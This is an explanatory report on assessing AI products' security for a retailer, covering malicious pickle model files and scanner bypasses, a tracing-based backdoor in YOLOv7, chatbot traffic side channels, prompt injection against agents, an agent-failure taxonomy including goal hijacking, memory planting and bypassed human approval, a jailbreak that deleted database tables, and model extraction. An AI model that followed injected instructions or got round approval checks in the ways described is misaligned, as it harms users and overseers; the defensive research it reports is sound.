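A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds a saved object. Loading the file runs its instructions one after another. The two that matter most for security are GLOBAL, which fetches a Python function by name, and REDUCE, which calls it with arguments from the file. They normally call whatever function creates the right kind of object, but an attacker can write a file that uses them to call a function that runs system commands, with a command the attacker has chosen.

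The pickle format allows data to run code when it is loaded by design, so an attacker doesn't need a bug. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source.

ExecuTorch's developers used pickle for ETRecords, files that help programmers debug a model. Cygan and colleagues built an ETRecord that ran a command on the computer of anyone who opened it, and found five places in the file where an attacker could hide such a command. Next to some of the unsafe calls, the developers had told their code checker to ignore a warning named "PYTHONPICKLEISBAD", so they evidently knew about the danger in general. They may have decided that it didn't matter for debugging files, which usually pass between colleagues.

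Many organizations rely on scanners that examine a pickle file before anyone loads it. (Taking apart a suspicious file by hand is work for a reverse engineer.) PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. This only works if the scanner reads the file exactly as PyTorch will, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways around it:

- An attacker could rename an ordinary pickle file so that it ended in ".bin". PickleScan chose its method from the name and failed with an error, while PyTorch looked at the contents and loaded the file.
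- An attacker could damage a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data, inside a compressed model file. PickleScan stopped with an error, but PyTorch ignored the damage.
- An attacker could call an internal part of a forbidden module. PickleScan then labeled the file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

PickleScan's maintainer fixed all three in version 0.0.31, but the problem is not limited to one tool. Python comes with three separate programs for reading pickle files, and no official specification defines how they should behave. Applegate and Kellas built a fuzzer that generates valid pickle files, runs each through all three readers and checks for differences in the errors or the stored data. They found 14 discrepancies, four of which could let a malicious file past security scanners because the scanners use one reader and the computer that loads the model uses another.

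JFrog, which sells its own scanning service, still prefers a well-maintained list of forbidden functions to a list of permitted ones because, it argues, strict permitted lists slow developers down until they bypass them. Its third example supports the other side fairly well, since a permitted list would have stopped an unfamiliar function by default. JFrog's more useful advice is to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. That rule would have defeated the first two tricks even before the repair, because both depended on someone treating a scanner error as a clean result.

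### What safer formats do and do not fix

The usual recommendation is to replace pickle with a format that stores only data. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickle models, explains that formats such as Safetensors and GGUF restrict a file to a predefined structure. A pickle file can instead contain instructions for building complex objects. A Safetensors file cannot contain an instruction to call a Python function, so switching to it removes the easiest attack. The retailer should switch wherever it can.

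A program that reads model files can have bugs even if the files don't use pickle. ExecuTorch's PTE files, for example, store structured data and a list of operations for the program to perform, and the reviewers found dozens of ways for a malicious file to cause trouble. ExecuTorch had a function to verify a PTE file's structure, but developers could leave it out to make the program smaller. If someone requested verification in a program built without it, ExecuTorch logged that the check was unavailable and loaded the file anyway.

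PyTorch has a setting, `weights_only=True`, that reads pickle files but permits only a limited set of harmless objects. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) reports that a malicious model loaded with this setting could still overwrite files on the user's computer when the user ran it. In January 2026, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded another flaw, in which a crafted file could corrupt memory despite the setting and potentially run code. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes this second flaw.

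That flaw affects one of the ExecuTorch repairs. The developers fixed the ETRecord problem by turning on `weights_only=True`, and Trail of Bits accepted this as a full resolution. The repair is a big improvement, but someone who opens an untrusted ETRecord with an older version of PyTorch is still exposed.

A program can't run a model from its weights alone. It also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and developers like formats that include everything in one file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools that offer such formats and advertise security. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning library, whose files describe a model in JSON, a plain text data format.

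Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that such names and documentation lead them to trust the settings. An overstated name can itself do some harm, because someone who sees "safe mode" may skip precautions they would have taken with an ordinary pickle file.

JFrog concludes that people should never load untrusted models, even in Safetensors. That conclusion goes further than its evidence, because none of the flaws it describes is in the loading of a Safetensors file. The advice is also hard to follow for a retailer that wants to use a free model. A more practical approach is to choose a known source and a format that holds only weights, keep the loading software up to date, and load the file in an isolated process that has no access to passwords or customer data. The format won't protect the retailer from a model that someone trained to misbehave,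 because that behavior is stored in the weights.

### YOLOv7 and the model that changed when converted

Trail of Bits had found many of the same problems three years earlier in YOLOv7, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 findings, five of them of high severity. Two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on a threat model, and two others then spent two engineer-weeks reviewing the code it identified.

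The threat model identified files from the internet as an important route of attack, and the reviewers found that YOLOv7 trusted such files completely. It stored models as pickle files. It also read model architectures from configuration files using `eval`, a Python function that runs whatever text it receives as code. If a dataset was missing, YOLOv7 looked for a download link in another configuration file and ran anything other than a web link to a zip file as a system command. Switching from pickle to Safetensors would not have fixed the `eval` or system command flaws.

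Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* stresses that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype that its authors never meant for critical use. Companies adopted it anyway. Trail of Bits tried several times to reach the maintainers but got no reply, so the flaws were still there when it published the results. The ExecuTorch developers' 37 repairs are a better outcome, and it would help the retailer to check whether anyone maintains a project before relying on it.

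The most unusual finding in YOLOv7 is a model differential, where the converted model behaves differently from the original. A PyTorch model is normally a Python program, but developers can convert it by tracing into TorchScript, a format that runs without Python. During tracing, PyTorch runs the model once on an example input and records the operations it performs. Developers then deploy this recording as the model.

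Tracing records the operations a model performs on an example input, which works well if the model performs the same operations every time. If the model contains a branch that depends on the input, the recording includes only the branch the example took. For example, a pedestrian detector might brighten dark photographs before looking for people. If a developer traces it with a bright photograph, the deployed model will have no brightening step and may miss people at night, even though the original passed every test.

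Crighton and colleagues found branches of this kind in YOLOv7. Trail of Bits used PyTorch's automatic trace checker to produce an input for which the original and traced models gave different outputs. Crighton and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the difference by publishing a model that misbehaves only after tracing, and only on certain images. Testing the original model would not reveal this backdoor. They described the backdoor but did not build it, and rated the finding medium in severity and difficult to exploit.

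A programmer could easily miss the flaw, because the relevant line calls a standard PyTorch function with suitable arguments and nothing crashes. The same review found an ordinary bug in how YOLOv7 uses traced models. The program corrects an invalid image size but then passes the uncorrected size to the traced model, which causes an error. A competent programmer can find that bug by following one variable, without knowing about neural networks. Recognizing the differential also requires knowing that tracing discards branches and that this can change what the model detects.

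A machine-learning specialist is likely to know about tracing but may miss the problem, because specialists usually measure a model's accuracy in the environment where they trained it, and there the original model performs as expected. To find the problem, they would need to notice that the deployment code traces the model, and that it does so only after saving and reloading it. Saving and reloading, combined with the unusual way YOLOv7 defines its models, removes the warnings PyTorch would otherwise give. The specialist would also need to know from the threat model that the model may come from a stranger.

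The automatic checker that confirmed the difference helps, but a programmer using it also has to know that tracing is worth checking and how to interpret the result. Converted models often differ from their originals in the last few decimal places, which is usually harmless, so someone has to distinguish these differences from serious ones, such as a pedestrian missing from the output. One person with both kinds of knowledge could do all of this.

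Crighton and colleagues recommend combining tracing with scripting, which converts the code itself and keeps its branches, and eventually replacing both with `torch.compile`, a newer PyTorch function. A team can also run the original and converted models on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Because a backdoor may respond to only a few images, the team should first find each branch in the model's code that depends on the input, then choose test images that reach it.

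## Penetration testing: attacking the application, its accounts and its infrastructure

Penetration testers attack the running system to find out whether a stranger could get a malicious model file onto the retailer's tablets. A code reviewer can show that such a file would corrupt a tablet's memory, but not whether a stranger could get it there, which depends on how the retailer has set up its network and accounts.

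Most of a penetration tester's routine is the same for an AI product as for any other. A tester hired by the retailer would start by scanning its internet addresses for services that accept connections. The scan might find the chat website, a staff login page and a server that a developer set up last year and forgot. The tester would then log in as an ordinary customer and request someone else's order, to see whether the order system checks who is asking. Next, they would compare the retailer's software versions with public lists of known flaws. If any of this works, the tester looks at what else they can reach with the access they gained. A compromised chat server is far worse if it holds the refund tool's credentials than if it holds only the returns policy.

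These old-fashioned problems are common in AI products. BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the abstract of a talk on Microsoft's AI red team, puts traditional security failures ahead of prompt injection and gives the example of credentials in a Copilot product's source code. The OpenClaw agent had similar problems after its launch in January 2026. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and within a week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials.

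The model changes what testers need from the client. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, recommends white-box tests because models are slow and inconsistent and produce a lot of text that someone has to read. Testers should get the model's standing instructions and a description of every system that feeds it or uses its output. They should also be able to interview someone who knows the design, which can show with little effort whether an exotic attack is worth trying.

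### The video file that sent requests

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a conventional attack on an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for reading and converting video. The attack used an m3u8 file, a playlist that normally lists the web addresses of a video's segments so that a player can download them in order.

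1. The testers scanned the services the application used.
2. They wrote a malicious m3u8 file to exploit the flaw in the old FFmpeg.
3. They uploaded it to the application as a user would upload any video.
4. They watched the application's responses for details of internal resources.

When FFmpeg processes a playlist like this, it can send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The requests come from the company's server, so they may reach machines that would refuse a connection from the internet. An internal administration page, for example, might accept requests from any computer on the same network. This weakness is called server-side request forgery, and Bullwinkel and colleagues classify its impact here as unauthorized privilege escalation.

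The attack didn't depend on the model's behavior, so a team that only typed prompts would have missed it. Every technique that Bullwinkel and colleagues list for this case comes from ATT&CK, the catalog of conventional attacks.

The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment where it could not reach network resources. The isolation is arguably more valuable than the update, because a program that opens strangers' videos will probably have another flaw someday, and an attacker who finds it will not be able to use it to send network requests.

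The same weakness has since turned up in the experiment tracker MLflow, which includes a gateway that forwards requests to AI models. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-71211* reports that a user could save any address, including an internal one, as the model's location, and the gateway would send requests there and return the full response.

### Development tools without a login

MLflow and the training dashboard TensorBoard still don't require a password by default, but current versions are harder to expose by accident. An MLflow server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless a developer adds a setting such as `--host 0.0.0.0`. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* lists further protections in version 3.5.0 and later, including checks that make it harder for a malicious web page in the developer's browser to send commands to the local server.

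MLflow's login has to be turned on with a separate option, `--app-name basic-auth`, as MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* explains. Opening the server to the network doesn't turn it on. An older version of the MLflow documentation gives `password1234` as the first administrator's password and tells users to change it immediately, so a tester would try it. OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) records that in versions 3.9.0 and earlier, some parts of the server answered requests without a login even when authentication was on.

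TensorBoard has accepted only local connections by default since version 2.0, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. It has no user accounts, and Stanford Sherlock's *Secure TensorBoard sessions with Sherlock OnDemand* (2019) reported no plan to add any. The default offers little protection on a shared computer, where anyone who can log in can open another user's session, according to ACCESS's *TensorBoard*. Researchers also open TensorBoard to the network on purpose. C3SE's *Tensorboard*, a university guide, gives the commands for doing so and warns that anyone on the internet can then see the result.

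Checking version numbers therefore isn't enough. If the retailer's data scientists share a training server, the tester should log in with an ordinary account and see which of these tools respond.

### Reading an encrypted chat from its size

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without breaking into anything, by measuring a side effect of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much data it sends. Security engineers call this a side channel.

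Chatbots have leaked information about their replies through the size of their encrypted messages. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the token's content but preserves differences in size. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that an eavesdropper on the network could work out the length of each token. When a service sent the whole reply so far with every new token, as some did, the eavesdropper only had to subtract the size of each message from that of the next.

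Lengths alone leave many possibilities. For example, "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. Weiss and colleagues narrowed these down by training language models to turn sequences of lengths into text, using each sentence they recovered as context for the next. They accurately reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

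Chatbots' stock phrases made this much easier. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on ordinary text instead of the target chatbot's replies, the success rate fell to 5%. When they trained it on the chatbot's replies but tested it on questions about unfamiliar topics, the rate was 28%.

The researchers reported the leak to vendors in February 2024. Most, including OpenAI and Microsoft, patched their systems within a month, but Anthropic and three smaller companies had not replied after six weeks. Vendors could pad each message with random text, which uses more bandwidth. They could also send tokens in groups or send the whole reply at once, but users would wait longer to see text.

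More than a year later, a related attack worked on 28 models, including several of OpenAI's. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted messages to identify conversations about the legality of money laundering. Their classifiers scored above 98% on 17 of the models. Sending tokens in groups did not reliably prevent the attack. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six at a time, and the best classifier still scored 91.2%.

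OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to deploy fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, which lowered the attack's score for one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that the attack is no longer a practical risk on its Azure service.

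That judgment is plausible despite a drop of less than five points, because a high score is less useful to an eavesdropper when the target topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with one money-laundering conversation per 10,000 others. For a model that had scored 93.4% without padding, an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the target conversations would be wrong about nearly 98% of those flagged. An eavesdropper who settled for a twentieth would have no false alarms in the same projection. Microsoft is probably right about mass surveillance, but a patient eavesdropper might still identify a few target conversations.

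If the retailer runs its own model, it is responsible for padding. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran open models on their own server and recorded the encrypted traffic. A classifier was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had replied, and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request the user had made. It chose from a known list of possible answers, which is easier than real eavesdropping. The experiment also doesn't test the commercial vendors' fixes.

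Some techniques that make models faster also leak information. In speculative decoding, a service quickly drafts several tokens and keeps those the main model accepts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that identified queries with more than 90% accuracy from the number of accepted tokens, which was visible in message sizes.

Another shortcut is to cache the work done on one prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the wait for the first token comes mostly from queueing and processing the prompt, so reusing the cached work shortens the wait. McDonald and Bar Or summarize an attack by Zheng and colleagues in which someone sharing a server with the victim sends guesses and notes which ones get a fast response. If the retailer's customers share a cache, a tester should try this attack with two test accounts.

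### Reading a chat from leftover memory

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a data leak in graphics processors. These chips have a small, fast area called local memory, where a program keeps numbers it needs repeatedly. Some processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there, even if the two programs belonged to different users. The code to read the leftover data can be less than ten lines long.

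On one AMD card, an attacker could collect about 181 megabytes of data while a fairly small language model answered a single query. Trail of Bits judged that the leaked weights would be enough to identify a publicly available model, which the attacker could then download. After that, the attacker needed to steal only the input to the model's final layer, about four kilobytes for each token produced. The attacker could then use the downloaded weights to repeat the final layer's calculation and recover the reply, apart from a few missing or incorrect words. To keep the demonstration simple, Trail of Bits replaced one of the victim program's calculation routines with a more typical one.

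The attacker must run a program on the same graphics processor while the victim is using it. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share processors between customers in a way that allowed this, but found no conclusive evidence. On phones and tablets, the attack worked only if the malicious app ran alongside the victim's app or someone switched quickly between them.

When the vulnerability was disclosed in January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still appeared vulnerable. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still considering what to do. NVIDIA said its processors were not affected. Testers can check an older device themselves, rather than rely on these statements, using programs published by Trail of Bits. One program fills local memory with a known number, and another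 looks for that number.

### Agents and the confused deputy

Agents are AI systems that act through tools, so an attacker may be able to use an agent's permissions instead of stealing a password. For example, a dishonest customer might persuade a support assistant to refund a stranger's order. The customer has no authority to issue refunds, but the assistant's refund tool does, so the payment provider receives a valid request from a valid account. Security engineers call the assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

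The retailer could instruct the assistant not to refund a customer for someone else's order. This would stop some attempts, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. The refund tool should therefore check who owns the order, which it can do by taking the customer's identity from the login session. The customer may still persuade the model to request a refund for someone else's order, but the tool will reject it.

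This is why permissions matter more than the wording of the prompt. It also means testers can bypass the model and send a stranger's order number directly to the refund tool. If the tool issues the refund, the retailer has a serious vulnerability, even if the model repeatedly refused the same request in chat.

nccdavid turns this into a general rule: treat the model as a possible attacker, limit it to the permissions of the person using it, and protect every internal service it can reach as if that service were public. The BlueHat India abstract has an example of what can happen otherwise. A simple jailbreak could delete tables from a production database that had Copilot turned on. If Copilot's account had only been able to read the database, the jailbreak could not have deleted anything.

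Limiting the model to the user's permissions doesn't help when the attacker is a third party. If a customer asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review contains instructions to cancel the customer's latest order, the assistant has permission to cancel it. nccdavid proposes using two models. The main model can call tools but never sees the reviews. It leaves a placeholder in its reply, a separate model with no tools writes the summary, and ordinary software puts the summary in the placeholder. A malicious review can then spoil the summary but can't cancel the order.

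This design prevents the main model from using what the reviews say. That is fine for summaries, but an agent that has to read an email and act on it can't be split up as cleanly. nccdavid acknowledges that the design doesn't solve the problem in every case.

### Seven ways agents fail

Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, based on tests of its own agents and interviews with outside developers. In June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents, it added seven more failures to the taxonomy. The examples below apply them to the retailer.

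| Failure mode | What happens | How it could affect the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behavior | A delivery plugin's description tells the assistant to refund every late parcel |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to the attacker's goal | A fake returns checklist includes a step that sends the refund to a new account |
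| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check | A compromised order-lookup agent claims to have a manager's authority |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | An agent that operates a screen follows instructions hidden in what it sees | Tiny text on a supplier's website tells the agent to change an order |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later decisions | A customer mentions an invented refund policy, then relies on it 20 messages later |
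| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools | A malicious discount-code server overrides the behavior of the refund server |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | A customer learns the largest refund that needs no review |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Categories such as supply chain compromise and MCP abuse overlap, since a poisoned tool description could count as either. They are therefore more useful as a list of things to test than for counting failures.

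Microsoft compares inter-agent trust escalation to the confused deputy problem, except that the attacker causes the confusion with ordinary language. It recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically, so that the coordinating agent doesn't have to accept other agents' descriptions of their own roles. The retailer should also add every plugin and tool description to its AI bill of materials, pin the versions it uses and review any change as it would a code change.

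Microsoft's testers relied on disclosure of an agent's design in many of their most damaging attacks, and often they only had to ask for it. A customer who knows the refund tool's exact name and what information it expects can target it directly, without the guesswork of a black-box test.

External content was the most reliable entry point for Microsoft's testers, who often used it to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where a single success could affect later sessions. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because each message looked harmless on its own. The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "high" and "very high" rather than as success rates, so the retailer can use them to decide what to test first but not to estimate how likely its own assistant is to fail.

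## Reverse engineering: learning how a closed model or product works

Microsoft's testers often learned how an agent worked by asking it. Assessors can't do this with most software, so without the source code they have to reverse engineer the finished product.

The retailer might use reverse engineering to learn how an antivirus program judges files when its maker won't explain, what a thief could copy from the retailer's own model on shop staff's tablets, or what a free model file downloaded from a stranger does. If the supplier will hand over the source code, the retailer should take it, because reverse engineering is slow and usually gives a less certain answer.

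### Reading a program and watching it run

Static analysis, which code reviewers use on source code, also works on finished files and programs. Dynamic analysis means running a program and recording what it does, such as which functions it calls and what it keeps in memory. Static analysis is safer for a suspicious file, but dynamic analysis can reveal things that exist only while the program runs, such as a decrypted model.

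Most programs reach users as machine code. A decompiler, such as Ghidra or IDA Pro, turns it into code resembling the programming language C. Compiling discards variable names and data structures and often rearranges the logic (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*), so a decompiler can't restore the original source. The realistic aim is readable code that does the same thing.

A model inside a phone app is often easier to recover than the app's code, because developers usually store it as a data file in one of a few standard formats. SafetyCore, for example, is a Google service for Android that detects nudity in images. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025, *Breaking SafetyCore*) found its model by searching its files for the signatures of these formats. One file had the letters "TFL3" near the start, which identify a TensorFlow Lite model.

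The structure of the model gave away its task. It took 224 by 224 by 3 numbers as input, the shape of a small color image, and produced four scores. Some of the scores rose above 0.5 when the researchers gave it explicit images, but stayed lower for harmless ones. The file stored quantized weights, in this case small integers, along with the two numbers needed to convert them back:

weight ≈ scale × (stored integer − zero point)

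For example, with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, a stored value of 60 becomes a weight of 1.0. The researchers converted the whole model this way, calculated how each pixel affected the scores, and made small changes to three harmless pictures. Google Messages, which uses SafetyCore, then blurred all three as possibly explicit. The same method can stop the model from recognizing an explicit image, although the researchers chose not to illustrate this.

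Encrypting the file would have prevented the static search, but the phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Someone with full control of the phone can intercept the decrypted model with a tool such as Frida, which inserts code into running programs. Guyomard and colleagues point out that most of the software that runs these models is open source, so the function to intercept is easy to find.

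Many models besides SafetyCore are exposed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. A tool called DeMistify could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps by automatically writing scripts to run them. More elaborate methods, such as reading models out of memory or through side channels, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

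### Taking apart a pickle file

If the stranger's free model is a pickle file, loading it could run a command the stranger chose, so the retailer should start with static analysis. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) introduced a tool for this called fickling. Python normally runs a pickle file's instructions in a small built-in interpreter. Fickling has its own interpreter, which works through the instructions without running any malicious code and translates them into ordinary Python that a person can read.

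Fickling's documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, demonstrates this with a pickle of the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Fickling turns the pickle into a syntax tree, a structured representation of Python code, which here just builds the list. In a malicious file, the tree would also include a function call unrelated to storing a model, and Fickling can search for such calls automatically. In another example, it labels a call to `eval` as "OvertlyBadEval", even though the text passed to `eval` is only a harmless list.

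The search can only find what the translation includes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1370* (2026) records that fickling left out imports from `builtins`, the module of basic Python functions such as `eval`, so a malicious file could pass the safety check. Fickling's developers fixed this by adding those imports to the tree. An assessor with a suspicious file should also read fickling's trace of the individual instructions, which doesn't depend on the safety check's list of warning signs.

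Fickling can also write pickle files, including malicious ones, as Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) describes. The retailer's testers could use it to add a harmless command to a model file and see whether the company's scanner detects it.

### From a compiled program back to a network

Some developers compile an entire network into machine code for a particular chip, leaving no separate model file to find. The reverse engineer then has to recover the network's operators (its individual calculations) and their settings, connections and weights.

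Liu, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, built a tool called BTD that does this for programs on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, extended the approach to other processors and to quantized models. Their tool, NeuroDeX, works in four steps:

1. It decompiles the program with Ghidra and collects the function that carries out each operator.
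2. It identifies each operator, partly from the sizes of its inputs and outputs and partly by having a language model read the decompiled code.
3. It works out the operator's settings.
4. It runs the program and records which memory each function uses. If one function reads its input from the place where another wrote its output, the two are connected. It then copies the weights from memory and rebuilds the network in PyTorch.

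The third step often needs only arithmetic. A convolution slides a small filter across an image. The stride is how far the filter moves each time, and the padding is how many extra rows the network adds at each edge. The heights of the input and output satisfy this equation, where the result of the division is rounded down:

output height = (input height + 2 × padding − filter height) / stride + 1

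If the input is 28 rows high, the filter is 3 and the output is 14, the stride can't be 1, because that would give at least 26 rows. A stride of 2 gives 13 rows without padding and 14 with a padding of 1, so NeuroDeX would choose a stride of 2 and a padding of 1. Other settings are visible in the code. For example, repeated multiplication by 0.020408, which is 1/49, shows that the program averages 7 by 7 squares of numbers.

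NeuroDeX needs only one valid input for the fourth step, because any input passes through the whole network. This makes compiled networks easier to analyze than most programs, where some code may run only under rare conditions.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 compiled networks. The models it rebuilt from the 88 non-quantized networks matched the originals after a few errors were corrected. For the eight quantized networks, the rebuilt model's top answer matched the original's 72% of the time. They also found that 57.9% of BTD's training examples for one compiler appeared in its test set. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, its average accuracy at identifying operators fell to between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler version. Compiling a model therefore delays someone trying to steal it, but the delay is probably getting shorter each year.

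### AI-assisted decompilation

Language models can make a decompiler's output much easier to read, and some now operate the decompiler themselves. In an experiment described in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), an agent used Ghidra to inspect functions and rename them according to what they seemed to do. It worked mainly from low-level instructions, so that the decompiler's mistakes would not mislead it.

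AI-assisted decompilation can produce code that reads well but behaves differently from the original. Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 C functions in many ways to produce 45,000 samples, then tested whether the functions recovered by AI-assisted methods gave the same outputs as the originals. The best method, Agent4Decompile, uses compiler errors and test results to repair its drafts. It succeeded 41% of the time on the compact machine code common in small devices.

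Results were much worse for languages other than C. In a smaller test with an open model of 31 billion parameters, 59% of recovered C functions behaved correctly after one round of compiler feedback. Almost all the recovered Rust functions compiled, but only about 1% behaved correctly, mostly because the test program couldn't call them in the expected way. Successful compilation therefore doesn't show that recovered code behaves correctly.

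Stronger models may do better, and some of the failures come from gaps in the tests. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) reports that a popular benchmark leaves out information a real program would contain, such as constants and the order of a function's inputs. Supplying this information raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol by up to 26.5% on functions that read stored data.

Attackers can also write a malicious program to deceive an AI assistant used to reverse engineer it. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) warns that prompt injection can reach an agent through Ghidra and influence its report. An assessor should check the agent's important conclusions against the code.

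### Model extraction through queries

All these methods require a copy of the program or file. If the retailer rents its model from another company, the retailer's customers and testers receive only the model's answers. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, structure or behavior from those answers. It calls for different defenses, such as limiting queries, because encrypting the file doesn't stop an attacker who only sends queries. Query limits don't help against someone who already has the file.

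Some attackers only want a model that does the same job about as well as the original. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead recovered exact information about commercial models, including the hidden width of several and the full final layer of two.

A language model summarizes the text it has read as a list of numbers called a hidden vector, and the length of this list is the hidden width. The final layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary:

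*z* = *Wx*

Here *x* is the hidden vector, *W* is the matrix and *z* is the list of scores. The model then converts the scores to probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, and the attack depends on this difference.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores in the last three columns.

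| Word | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *x* = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, *x* = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, *x* = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| order | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| sorry | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| yes | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| no | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The score for "yes" after prompt 2, for example, is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In every row, the score for prompt 3 is the sum of the scores for prompts 1 and 2, so the third prompt added no information. Tripling the scores for prompt 1 and subtracting those for prompt 2 would give the scores for a fourth prompt with the hidden vector (0, 5).

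This happens because every list of scores is a multiple of the first column of *W* plus a multiple of the second. The number of independent lists, called the rank, therefore can't exceed 2, however many prompts the attacker sends. In general, the rank is at most the hidden width, and it equals the hidden width if the attacker collects enough scores and both *W* and the hidden vectors use every available dimension.

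Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The attacker uses singular value decomposition to measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. The values are large for real directions and tiny for rounding errors, so the attacker estimates the width by finding the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and got within one of the true width on five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

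The same calculation recovers *W*, but not uniquely. For example, doubling the first column of *W* and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that many models fix the length of the hidden vector, which lets an attacker narrow the possibilities to rotations of the true matrix. The attacker cannot determine which rotation is correct by making more queries.

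Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let users add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attackers used the most likely token as a reference and boosted four others into the top five. They then subtracted the boost and compared each token with the reference. By repeating this with other tokens, they could reconstruct the full list of relative scores.

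Researchers recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20 in total and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 Turbo model cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering its final layer would cost about $2,000. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

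OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. As one defense, the researchers suggested prohibiting queries that use both the bias and the log probabilities, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log probabilities is not enough, because an attacker can still adjust the bias until a different token ranks first. A provider could also add noise to the scores. In Khilar's toy model, the width was still recoverable when the noise was as large as the scores, although the recovered matrix became steadily less accurate as the noise increased.

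A model's width gives a rough idea of its size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer and no obvious way to recover deeper layers. Khilar argues that the obstacle is missing information rather than inadequate technique. In a small test network, the outputs did not determine 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one deeper matrix, because the inputs never exercised them.

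### The Cylance antivirus

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to judge whether files were malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber reverse engineered the program, showing what an attacker could learn from a finished AI product.

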